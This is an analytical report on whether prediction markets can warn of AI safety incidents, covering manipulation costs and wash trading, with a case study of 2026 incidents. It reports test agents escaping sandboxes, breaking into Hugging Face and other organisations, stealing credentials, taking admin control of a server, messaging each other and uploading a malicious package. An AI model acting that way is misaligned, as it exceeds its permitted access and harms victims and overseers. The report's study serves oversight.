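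The automated account that placed the order of 78 units commented that it put the chance at 18%, mainly because the incidents that the developers had disclosed so far did not involve stolen weights. One of these, a breach of an internal OpenAI forum in 2023, became public only in 2024. A comment on a separate order of 62 units gave the chance as about 25%, because thieves would have to get in and take the weights rather than other data, and the developer would then have to announce the theft. The account behind the 78-unit order stopped after staking 140 units in total, while the price was still more than twice its estimate. A trader who thinks a price is wrong will correct it only as far as her budget and appetite for risk allow.

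The size of the order also lets us estimate the effect of a larger one. If Manifold's usual formula, described in the first section, alone set the price, about 1,900 units would have raised the price from 41% to 90%, signalling an alarm, and about 2,700 would have lowered it to 5%, signalling an all-clear. At the 2024 rate, those orders would have cost about $19 and $27.

### The cost of raising and lowering a price

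Ford and Koch used Robin Hanson's formula for their internal markets, which makes the cost of moving a price easy to calculate. It is called the logarithmic market scoring rule. With *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares sold, the market maker has taken in b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), apart from a constant. A purchase of Yes shares changes only *y*, and the price of No is e^(n/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. Raising Yes from *p* to *q* therefore costs

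b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

Buying No shares to lower the Yes price from *q* back to *p* costs b × ln(q / p). The table shows the cost of both orders when *b*, which sets the market's liquidity, is $1,000.

| Order | Cost | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Yes, from 2% to 20% | $203 | gain of $2,303 | loss of $203 |
| Buy No, from 20% to 2% | $2,303 | loss of $2,303 | gain of $203 |

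An insider who knows that an incident has happened and will come out in time can make $2,303 by raising the price to 20%. Somebody who wants to cause a false alarm can raise it just as far for $203. Both amounts are proportional to *b*, so they fall to about $23 and $2 when *b* is $10 and rise to about $230,000 and $20,300 when *b* is $100,000. A larger *b* therefore rewards insiders more and makes manipulation more expensive, but somebody has to fund the market.

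More liquidity also reduces the effect an honest engineer with little money can have on the price. If she spends $50 on Yes at 2%, the price rises to 6.8% when *b* is $1,000, but only to 2.05% when *b* is $100,000, a change nobody would notice. Making the market expensive to manipulate therefore also prevents small traders from moving the price noticeably, unless many of them buy at once.

At low prices, raising an alarm takes much less money than removing one. A trader who sees a false alarm at 20% and wants to return it to 2% has to stake $2,303 to make $203. If the true chance is 2%, her average gain is about $153, or 6.6% of her stake. She may have to wait months for it, so she might reasonably leave the price alone.

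The same arithmetic makes it expensive for a company to suppress a true alarm. After the engineer's $50 purchase, the company would have to stake $1,221 on No to get the price back to 2%. She could then raise it again for another $50, because the company would in effect be offering her cheap shares. The company would succeed only if she ran out of money or gave up, which a lone engineer might soon do.

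These figures assume the manipulator holds her shares to the end. If nobody else trades, she can sell them back to the market maker for what she paid, less any fees. A week-long false alarm would then cost her almost nothing.

### Standing offers on Polymarket and Ventuals

On an exchange with an order book, the cost of moving the price depends on the offers other traders have open. The forum post *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity* examined the order book for Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation about two weeks after the Pentagon dispute. Moving the price from 90% to 75% would have taken $59 counting the offers on one side of the book, or $370 counting both. Astral Codex Ten had reported a price fall of about the same size.

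The post also found that a sale of $40,000 would have moved the Ventuals contract on Anthropic by about 10%. One person could therefore have caused most of that weekend's fall and recovery by selling on the news and buying back the next day. The post raises this only as a possibility, and the $40,000 figure is based on the order book at the time of writing, not the one from the weekend of the dispute. The post also estimated that a skilled trader who recognised the fall as an overreaction could have earned $1,875, a sum for which few professionals would watch a market around the clock.

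Other contracts on the dispute were also thin. In late February a $1,000 trade would have moved the price of a related Polymarket contract by about 20 points. On Kalshi the buying and selling prices were so far apart that the last recorded price could jump by more than 20 points depending on whether the latest trader had bought or sold.

A snapshot of the order book shows only what it costs to move a price briefly. One reader of the post gave the example of a Kalshi contract on whether people will colonise Mars by 2050. About $500 would have pushed it to 85%, but the reader guessed that holding it there for more than a few hours would cost millions, because people would rush to sell at such an absurd price. Astral Codex Ten once tested this with the permission of Manifold's chief executive, spending 200 units (about $2) to push a contract on a scandal involving him from 4% to 95%. The price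 was back at 4% within 40 minutes.

Another reader argued that small markets still forecast well. By Polymarket's own figures, the mean squared error is 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 in trading and 0.02 for those above $1 million. A 70% forecast of something that then happens has an error of 0.09. But an average over all small markets can't show how they respond to manipulation, because probably no one has tried to manipulate most of them.

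### What happened to 817 manipulated prices

The best evidence on how long a bet's effect on the price lasts comes from Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed bets on Manifold and watched how other traders responded. Their sample contained 817 Yes/No markets on subjects such as elections, wars, sport and AI. They bought Yes in a randomly chosen third until the price rose by five points, bought No in another third until it fell by five, and left the rest alone. Because they assigned the markets at random, any lasting difference between the groups must come from their bets or from luck.

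| Time after the bet | Gap between markets pushed up and pushed down | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| One week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units to move by five points, so each push cost at most $2. More than half of the effect remained after two months. Upward pushes seem to have lasted slightly better than downward ones, but the difference could be due to chance. A regulator that waited two days before acting on a price change would have filtered out few of these pushes.

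Other traders undid more of the push in some markets than in others. Over the first week, they undid 47% of it where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question and 23% where it did not. They undid 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest. Both differences are only weakly significant. The contrast was clearest for recent activity, with traders undoing about half of the push in markets where somebody had traded in the previous day and 19% elsewhere. Even in the busiest quarter of markets, which had 56 traders on average, only 37% of the push disappeared in a week.

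Rasooly and Rozzi explain the pattern with a model of traders who dislike risk and differ in their beliefs. When someone raises the price from 0.50 to 0.55, a trader who thinks the probability is 0.50 buys some No shares. She stops before the price returns to 0.50, because each further share adds risk and offers less profit. In a simulation with eleven such traders, the price recovered only about 40% of the way. More traders have more money to push the price back, so it recovers further and faster.

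The model also lets traders learn from the price. Each trader's new belief is λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief, where λ is between 0 and 1. A trader ignores the price when λ is 0 and adopts it as her belief when λ is 1, in which case the push is never undone. This would explain why a forecast on Metaculus helped, since it gave traders something other than the price to go by. Outsiders trading a contract on a secret incident have almost nothing but the price to go by, so they are likely to treat a stranger's push as information.

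Play money does not seem to explain the result. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders reversed much of the move, perhaps somewhat faster than in the first experiment, but prices in the two groups still differed on each of the six days measured. The sample was small, and Manifold closed these markets on the day data collection was due to end.

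The experiment's cost rule excluded most markets with prices near 0% or 100%, where a contract on a rare safety incident would normally trade. It also excluded markets that were expensive to move. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that price changes would last longer in those markets, because reversing them takes more money and a large bet looks better informed, but nobody has tested this. They also think their single small bets understate the danger of manipulation, since a real manipulator could keep buying.

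### Why earlier experiments were more reassuring

Economists used to believe that other traders would quickly undo any manipulation. In a field experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Rhode and Strumpf examined known and suspected attacks on American election markets since the Wall Street betting of the 1880s, and added their own experiment on the 2000 presidential election. The effects of manipulation faded in these markets too.

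These results are weaker than they sound. Camerer withdrew his bets, and racegoers largely agree on the right odds because they have seen many similar races. Rhode and Strumpf's experiment had only 15 bets in two related markets, too few to detect an effect that fades slowly. Nobody knows where prices would have gone without the historical attacks.

Most laboratory markets gave similar results. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found in 2006 that informed traders corrected prices distorted by manipulators. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* tested something closer to early warning. Traders with private information exchanged simple assets, and observers who saw only the prices had to estimate what the assets were worth. When the experimenters gave some traders a reason to care what the observers believed, those traders tried to distort prices, but the observers' estimates were no less accurate.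 In other laboratory markets, determined manipulators with enough money did mislead observers, though the standing offers to buy and sell remained informative.

In the reassuring experiments, several traders had real information and knew they had it. A market would resemble those experiments in the week when a developer's security team, managers and lawyers all know of an incident, if they are willing to trade, but not in the weeks before, when one engineer knows about a faulty seal and everyone else is guessing.

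### From a moved price to a news story

A manipulator who wants to reach the public has to move the price and also needs someone to repeat it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured both steps for 2024 and 2025 in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, using 173.7 million Polymarket trades and 6,990 English-language news articles.

The cost estimate comes from comparing changes in each contract's price with the net amount spent buying it during ordinary trading. The slope of that relationship gives the net spending that usually accompanies a five-point move. The median was $21,773, but the amount varied by subject, from $6,800 in culture and $8,144 in technology to $110,183 in sport.

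A contract on a safety incident would probably take even less money to move than the technology figure suggests. Ibrahim and Zaki included only contracts with at least 1,000 trades, and detected a reliable relationship in just 43% of those. The thinly traded contract on Anthropic's valuation would have been among the smallest in any such sample.

They then found 44,976 price moves of at least five points during bursts of one-sided trading. News articles cited the contract's price within a week in about 1.4% of cases, though the study's breakdown by subject implies a rate nearer 2.7%. In technology the rate was 0.68%. Coverage depended much more on how prominent a market already was than on how far its price had moved.

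| Prominence of the contract | Median cost of a five-point move | Cited within a week | Cost divided by citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Middle fifth | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

Markets that are cheap to move are also rarely cited, and the differences in cost and citations nearly cancel out. Ibrahim and Zaki call the ratio in the last column "epistemic leverage" and conclude that the danger comes from the few prominent markets that newsrooms already follow. A campaign or a government could easily afford a million dollars. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that the ratio is not the price of buying a news story, because many of these price moves followed real news that journalists would have reported anyway, and a trader who moves a price can later sell her shares.

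Their reassurance about obscure markets does not apply to early warning, because a safety regulator would be watching exactly the obscure contracts that newsrooms ignore. If the regulator sets an alarm on a price, anyone who knows or guesses the threshold can trigger it for the amount in the second column or less, without needing a journalist to report the price.

### Trading volume can be faked

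The amount of money that has changed hands can be a misleading guide to whether a price is trustworthy, because traders can inflate it by wash trading, which means buying from and selling to themselves. Suppose Ana controls two accounts. She sells 1,000 Yes shares from one to the other at 20 cents each, sells them back at the same price, and does this 50 times. She has created $20,000 of recorded volume without taking any risk or adding any information. If the exchange charges no fee, it has cost her nothing.

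Her wash trades can also set the displayed price. If the best standing offers are to buy at 15 cents and to sell at 35, she can trade with herself at any price in between, and that becomes the last recorded price. This would be enough to set off an alarm based only on the last trade.

The markets that resisted Rasooly and Rozzi's attempts to move the price had more people ready to trade against those attempts. Volume was only a sign of this, and wash trading raises volume without adding such people. The number of traders is a slightly better guide, although one person can open many accounts. It is safer to calculate from the order book, several times over a few days, how much it would cost to move the price by ten points, because anyone who leaves offers standing risks losing money on them.

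### Telling a push from a warning

The pattern of trading after a price jump also gives some indication of whether to believe it. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes a score for how credible a price move is, calculated by multiplying three numbers. The first compares price swings over half an hour with those over five minutes, and is above 1 if the price keeps moving in the same direction. The second is high when most trading is on one side, and the third is high when many traders took part rather than a few large ones.

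Nechepurenko applied the score to Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. After the June debate with Joe Biden, the price rose by 11 points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it started. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, it rose by almost the same amount and stayed there. The score was 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt. Both values are rough because he had no data on how concentrated the trading was and assumed a moderate level throughout.

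Such a score would work badly for safety incidents, because an engineer who buys alone produces the concentrated trading that it marks down. A manipulator with several accounts could make one-sided buying look like the work of many people. The difference between a real warning and a false one may show up within hours in a busy election market, but in a market with 36 traders both can consist of a single order. Nechepurenko also reports that a given order moved the election price more than ten times as far early in the contract's life as near the end, so a newly opened contract is the hardest to interpret.

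### Who could raise or silence an alarm

Almost anyone, even a student, could afford to raise an alarm on a contract like the one on stolen weights. On a typical Polymarket technology contract, a competitor, a campaigner or an investor who has bet against the company's shares could do it with a few thousand dollars. The investor has the clearest motive, because a small loss on the contract could bring a large gain on the shares. When the Pentagon planned its market on geopolitical trouble in 2003, the economist Joseph Stiglitz raised the same worry about markets with few participants, and also feared that they could create a false sense of security.

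A large developer could easily afford to buy enough No shares to keep the price of Yes low in any of the markets described here, but doing so would be risky. If the incident came out, the company would lose its stake, and investigators could look for the buyer on Polymarket's public ledger. A company that wanted to escape scrutiny might do better to raise false alarms by buying Yes, because a regulator would probably stop responding after a few of them.

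Manipulation of this kind has probably happened in elections. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, a study of transactions on the exchange Intrade, found evidence suggesting that one large trader had manipulated prices around the 2012 presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the more the public trusts a market, the more reason people have to manipulate it. A contract on an AI developer's safety may be free of manipulation today mainly because no regulator acts on its price.

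Other traders are most likely to reverse a misleading price change when it is absurdly large, many of them are active, and they have another forecast to compare the price with. A small change in a thinly traded contract about a secret incident meets none of these conditions. Only the developer's staff would know for certain that the price was signalling a false alarm, and Polymarket and Kalshi forbid them to trade. The developer can publicly deny the incident, but it would also do so if it were hiding a real one.

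## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the markets on them

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that can run commands and pursue a task on its own. These incidents closely resemble the invented incident in which an agent escapes through a faulty seal, but this time the companies have published a dated account of what their staff knew.

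The public learned what each developer's agents had done within a week of the developer finding out. Anthropic did not find out for about three months. A few contracts on AI incidents were already trading, but most were tiny and their rules fitted the real events badly.

### Who knew what, and when

In the first incident, OpenAI's agents got onto the public internet during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates for this incident come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The dates for the second come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two other incidents took longer to become public. One involved Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June and became public in September. The other happened at Google in May, and the company confirmed it in September.

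| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | When it told anyone outside | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's three breaches | from April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | no date | no date | September |
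| Google | May | no date | no date | September |

Hugging Face announced the breach on Thursday 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to credentials that its agents had stolen, and the two companies compared their findings on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its agents' role on 21 July.

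Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, counts the ten days from the intrusion. OpenAI says it did not know about the intrusion for nine of those days.

Anthropic began looking for incidents only because of OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and started to review 141,006 past test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents. It notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the three victims on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one victim when it published its account. The two it had reached had noticed nothing. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written summary, places the breaches between April and July.

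### How much warning a trade could have given

The table shows the longest lead time that a market could have given for each incident if a well-funded contract on it had existed and an employee had bought Yes as soon as the developer knew.

| Incident | Period when the developer did not know | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 20 July (9 days) | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April to 23 July (12 to 16 weeks) | 7 days |
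| Australian Medicare portal | no date | at most 15 weeks |
| Google | no date | at most 22 weeks |

The last two figures are upper limits. They run from the earliest possible day of the incident to the end of September, as if somebody had known from the start. If those developers also took months to notice, the true figures would be much lower.

Seven days' warning in Anthropic's case would have been useful to a customer or a regulator, but it would have come after the harm. One of the company's models had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. No trade in late July could have helped the owners of those systems avoid the harm, though a warning could have prompted them to change their passwords a few days sooner.

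The people best placed to trade on OpenAI's role may have been Hugging Face's investigators rather than OpenAI's staff. The investigators found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence and told OpenAI on 20 July. If they had found it a few days earlier, they could have suspected OpenAI before OpenAI suspected itself. They also knew about the breach before the public did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* reproduces the start of their 16 July announcement, which says they had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so a trade on the breach itself could have given up to three days' notice.

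Some of the evidence was public. The agents left commands and stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories, and between 9 and 13 July they created nearly a million shortened web links. An outsider could in principle have noticed these traces and bet on an incident. The researchers who reconstructed the attack from such traces published their work on 25 September, ten weeks too late to give early warning.

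### What OpenAI's staff knew before the intrusion

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of the hazard before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff had seen | Before the intrusion | Before OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 days | 56 days |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using an internal server to reach other systems | 14 days | 24 days |
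| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of that server | 6 days | 16 days |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these early signs when the technical report came out. They look alarming in hindsight, but the on-call staff who handled the 27 June alert advised that the test did not need to stop. After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, told the server's maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing the day after that. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

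The people with the best information therefore had no strong reason to expect the agents to attack another company. In late June, a responder might have valued a contract on such an attack at a few cents. Morton Thiokol's engineers might have priced theirs similarly, since the accident they feared had not happened on any earlier flight.

Her position would have been completely different if the contract had paid out when an OpenAI agent got unauthorised internet access. The team that saw this happen around 26 May would have known that the contract's condition had been met, eight weeks before OpenAI told the public. But without the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might never have mentioned it, and a contract settled on public reports would then have resolved No.

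OpenAI may also have had no duty to publish. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that state laws on reporting AI incidents may not have covered even the attack on Hugging Face.

Two employees apparently warned top executives by email months before the incident, and the executives ignored them, according to the opening of a *New York Times* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. This is the best argument for a market in this episode, because it is the situation Strumpf described, in which managers fail to pass on a warning. If the two had thought an incident had a 20% chance of happening that year and a contract had traded at 5%, their buying could have raised the price and alerted people outside the company. But the warning would have been vague, covering only the year as a whole, and Polymarket and Kalshi would have forbidden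 the two employees to trade.

### Nine days in which outsiders could have guessed

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July should have raised traders' estimates of the chance that another developer had had a similar accident, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also test their models' hacking skills. Anthropic announced its own nine days later. By late August, Axios reported, Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

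This would have given an earlier warning than any Anthropic employee could have, without breaking any rule. It depends on traders treating one company's accident as evidence about another company. They did this quickly after the Challenger was lost, when four companies were possible culprits, but those companies' shares traded in large markets that thousands of people watched.

There was a similar chance in the five days from 16 to 21 July, when it was public knowledge that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face but nobody had said whose it was. A contract for each leading developer could have collected guesses, but these would have rested on general knowledge of who had agents capable of such an attack, since OpenAI itself did not know until the fifth day.

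### The contracts that existed

The market closest to the events of July was Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* Two other Manifold markets, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* and *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, had covered incidents in the previous year. Kalshi had a contract on whether a leading developer would pause research for safety reasons. Its trading figures are in ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied a question from Metaculus.

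| Contract | Traders | Amount traded | Price and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious company damage from an AI agent in 2026 (Manifold) | 7 | 922 units | 21%, April 2026 |
| Types of AI safety incident in 2025 (Manifold) | 20 | 961 units | 40% for a cyber incident caused by a misaligned agent, April 2025 |
| First real AI safety incident in 2025 (Manifold) | 18 | 2,330 units | 40%, October 2025 |
| Pause on large training runs before 2026 (Manifold, from Metaculus) | 57 | no figure | 12%, May 2025 |
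| Research pause at a leading developer before 2027 (Kalshi, from ClearMarket) | no figure | about $5,000 | 10%, June 2026 |

The 922 units on the first contract were worth about $9 at Manifold's 2024 rate. Another Manifold contract, on whether a major technology company would publicly pause AI development over safety, had three traders. The contract on stolen weights had 36 traders, more than most of these contracts, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reported the theft of any weights.

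Three of the five contracts had expired before the incidents became public. The prices of the other two come from copies made in April and June, and no price history could be found for the days around 16, 21 or 30 July, so whether they moved before or after the disclosures is unknown. With only seven traders, a price movement would have been weak evidence.

### Seven conditions and seven traders

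The Manifold contract on serious damage pays out only if seven conditions all hold. The Hugging Face incident is a good test of them because an outsider would expect the contract to cover it. Either Hugging Face or OpenAI could count as the victim, since OpenAI's agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own network and, according to Axios, could read 956 secrets stored there.

| Condition | Hugging Face as the victim | OpenAI as the victim |
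|---|---|---|
| The incident occurs in 2026 | met | met |
| The company was worth over $10 billion beforehand | depends on its valuation | met |
| The company's insiders started the agent and did not intend it to damage the company | not met, because OpenAI started it | met |
| The agent's own action caused the damage | met | met |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion, or the company goes bankrupt or loses half its value | no sign of this | no sign of this |
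| The agent was the main cause of that damage | does not arise | does not arise |
| The agent is a model that can run commands | met | met |

The contract should therefore resolve No on these facts, whichever company one chooses. The third condition also excludes all three of Anthropic's victims. Someone who had learned of either developer's incidents in advance would have done better to buy No than Yes, and any resulting fall in the price would have looked reassuring.

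The creator had sensible reasons for most of the conditions. A trader asked whether a costly bug written by Anthropic's Claude would count, and the creator added the fourth condition in reply. An automated account then commented that this excluded most of the near misses it had considered, and that it would wait before betting. Clearer wording helped the traders agree on what they were betting on, but it also excluded more of the incidents most likely to happen.

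Extra conditions lower a contract's price without making incidents less likely. If a damaging incident were certain, and had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of seven conditions, the contract would be worth 0.8⁷, or about 21 cents. It traded at 21 cents in April. A reader could not have told from the price whether traders thought incidents were unlikely or the rule was hard to satisfy.

### The quarrel over the 2025 markets

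The markets on 2025 failed in the opposite direction because their wording was too vague. The contract on the "first real AI safety incident" came from a list of predictions by Rob Toews, who writes for *Forbes*. It was to resolve according to Toews's own later judgement of his prediction, even if everyone else disagreed. He had written that the incident would probably harm nobody and might consist of a model secretly copying itself to another server.

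The price was 40% in October 2025. A trader called ProjectVictory objected that Toews had made questionable judgements before, and offered to bet the price down to 20% if the contract had stricter criteria and a different judge. If other traders thought the same way, about half of the 40% reflected an expectation that Toews would judge generously.

ProjectVictory then created the second market, with a separate definition for each type of incident. A "serious incident" had to involve a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. A "cybersecurity incident" had to reveal sensitive data, give access to protected systems or delete important data in a working system. An incident counted as misaligned behaviour by an agent only with unambiguous proof that the system had acted "maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals that neither its user nor its developers intended.

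Another trader, WilliamGunn, replied that no incident would ever meet that standard, so the result would reveal more about the person judging it than about AI. He suggested asking what the creator would believe, or relying on a public database of AI incidents. ProjectVictory answered that the aim was to avoid resolving Yes on rumours and agreed to consult the databases.

The events of 2026 support WilliamGunn's objection. OpenAI's agents clearly caused a cybersecurity incident under ProjectVictory's definition, but whether they were misaligned in the contract's sense is much harder to settle, even with a long technical report. OpenAI used the words "misaligned models" in the heading of one of its posts on the subject, yet its report describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their test. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals of their own.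 It considered its incidents closer to an operational failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Honest judges could therefore read the same documents and disagree about how to resolve the contract.

Even a trader who knew everything about the attack in advance would have had to guess the judge's opinion of the agents' motives. A contract on whether an agent had entered another company's systems without permission would not have required that guess.

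### Kalshi's contract on a pause

The Kalshi contract used real money and listed its sources. Under its formal terms, Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Several events in the summer of 2026 could qualify.

| Event | When it became public | Does it meet the terms? |
|---|---|---|
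| Anthropic stops all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | 30 July | Yes, if testing counts as AI research |
| OpenAI stops training the main model behind the attack, and models derived from it, on 25 July | August, in the technical report | Yes, unless a pause has to be temporary |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | 18 August | Apparently yes |

The last of these is the clearest, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported it on the day of the announcement. But a trader could have had grounds to claim her dollar payout almost three weeks earlier. The Metaculus question required a developer to announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size, so the first two events would not have counted.

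Kalshi's two descriptions of the contract also differ over who must confirm the pause. The formal terms accept releases from the four companies as well as reporting by *The New York Times*. The shorter rule shown to traders, which Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces, mentions only the newspaper. Longterm Wiki concluded that traders were in effect betting on whether the newspaper would publish a certain kind of article. It is unclear how Kalshi dealt with the announcement of 18 August, because the latest available copy of the contract dates from June.

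The June price may not have been an early warning, even though it came less than two weeks after a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet. ClearMarket shows 10% on 3 June and Solflare shows 13% on 8 June, but the two sites may have recorded different kinds of price, such as the last trade and the lowest offer. Only $4 was traded in the 24 hours before the 3 June price, so one small order could account for the whole rise.

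Even the amount traded is uncertain. Longterm Wiki put it at about $27,000 in February and ClearMarket put it at $5,000 in June, although the total traded can't fall. Longterm Wiki may have counted contracts and ClearMarket dollars, since 27,000 contracts at an average of 18 or 19 cents would cost about $5,000.

The rules bar employees of the four developers and of *The New York Times* from trading, as well as anyone with material non-public information. The contract would have been a late indicator of the incident anyway, because OpenAI announced the pause four weeks after it publicly disclosed the attack. Outsiders could still have learned something from the price about how the company would respond.

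### What the valuation contracts could show

The July incidents could not affect the prices of the two contracts that had fallen when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ventuals had closed in June, and Anthropic had already passed the $500 billion mark that decided the Polymarket contract.

Polymarket later had a busier contract on what Anthropic would be worth when it listed its shares. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed $319,365 of trading and these prices:

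| Value at listing | Price |
|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 1.5% |
| $1.25 to $1.5 trillion | 6.5% |
| $1.5 to $1.75 trillion | 65.5% |
| $1.75 to $2 trillion | 18% |
| $2 to $2.25 trillion | 7% |
| Above $2.25 trillion | below 2% |

The last price on Ventuals, a few weeks before the incidents became public, implied a value of $1.62 trillion, in the middle of the most popular range. So there is no sign that the breaches did lasting damage to what investors expected Anthropic to be worth. This is weak evidence, because the contracts measure slightly different things, five months of other news separate the two prices, and growth in the company's sales could have hidden a loss. No price history from late July could be found for this contract, or for any contract on OpenAI's value, so a fall that lasted a day or two may have gone unrecorded.

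A small reaction would not be surprising. Anthropic's agents broke into three outside organisations, and the most serious breach exposed a database with several hundred rows. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm at Hugging Face as limited. The victims bore much of the cost, and the developers' investors would be affected only through lawsuits, new rules or delays.

### Albanie's call for a market on each developer

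In September 2026 Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind called for markets on incidents at each AI lab. Most existing contracts group the labs together. Kalshi's contract covers four developers and, like the contract on five cryptocurrency exchanges, would not show which one was in trouble. Separate contracts with the same wording would show this, and after 21 July they could also have shown whether traders expected OpenAI's trouble to recur at Anthropic or Google.

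Comparing prices across labs could easily mislead, however. Anthropic found its three breaches only because it reviewed its old test runs, and a developer that never looked would have had nothing to disclose. Suppose two labs each have a 50% chance of having had such a breach. The first reviews its records thoroughly and would find and publish 90% of breaches, while the second would find and publish 10%. A contract that pays $1 if a breach is publicly reported would then be worth 45 cents for the first lab and 5 cents for the second.

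If customers or regulators treated the higher price as a sign of danger, they would punish the careful lab for its review and discourage the other lab from starting one. Better-informed traders could not correct this, because both prices would be right.

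## Which incidents a market could detect and what it would need

A separate market on each AI developer, as Albanie proposed, would warn of some incidents much better than others. A price can only reflect what traders know or can infer, so the table sorts incidents by who knows about them before the public does. Each lead time is the longest warning that a price gave, or could have given, in one real case.

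| Kind of incident | Who knows beforehand | What a price could show | Example and lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow deterioration | Many staff, each knowing a little | Falling confidence over weeks, or a sudden drop when trading opens | Microsoft's late software, 2004: about three months |
| Incident known inside but not disclosed | Security staff, managers, lawyers | A rise towards certainty, if any of them trade | Equifax's breach, 2017: up to 40 days |
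| Scheduled decision, such as a release or pause | The people planning it | That it is coming, and sometimes when | The statement on extinction risk, 2023: about a week |
| Sudden accident | A few people who fear it | A small rise at most | Challenger, 1986: none |
| Failure nobody has noticed | Nobody | A higher general risk, inferred from similar cases | Anthropic's breaches, 2026: up to nine days |

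A prediction market is unlikely to help prevent harm unless safety deteriorates slowly. At an AI developer, the deterioration might be a growing backlog of security alerts that dozens of employees in different parts of the company can see. But the Microsoft market was internal, so outsiders would have learned nothing from its price.

By the time staff know of an incident, the harm has usually happened, so even a market price near certainty only helps people limit the damage. A scheduled pause also comes late, because a developer that stops its research for safety reasons has probably already found something wrong.

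The nine days for Anthropic run from OpenAI's announcement to Anthropic's own. Partway through that period, Anthropic searched its records, and after that the breaches were known inside the company but not yet disclosed.

### Contracts on early signs

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) divides an incident into stages. In the invented case of the escaped agent, the faulty seal is a hazard, and running an agent behind it creates a hazardous situation. The result is a near miss if the agent gets out but touches nothing, and a harm event if it damages another company's servers.

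A contract on near misses could give a warning before anyone is harmed. Near misses are presumably also more common than harmful incidents, so traders would get more practice. But outsiders rarely hear of them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that public incident databases covered tangible harm from AI systems already in use, but not near misses or vulnerabilities.

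Outsiders can see some other early signs, such as departures of safety staff, delayed releases and inquiries by regulators. Contracts on these are easy to resolve, but their prices are weak evidence about incidents unless the signs and incidents are strongly linked. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of an incident in any quarter. Releases are delayed in 40% of quarters with an incident and 20% of those without, or 21% of all quarters. A delay raises the chance of an incident from 5% to 9.5%. If the price of a contract on a delay jumps from 21 to 50 cents, the implied chance of an incident rises only to about 6.7%.

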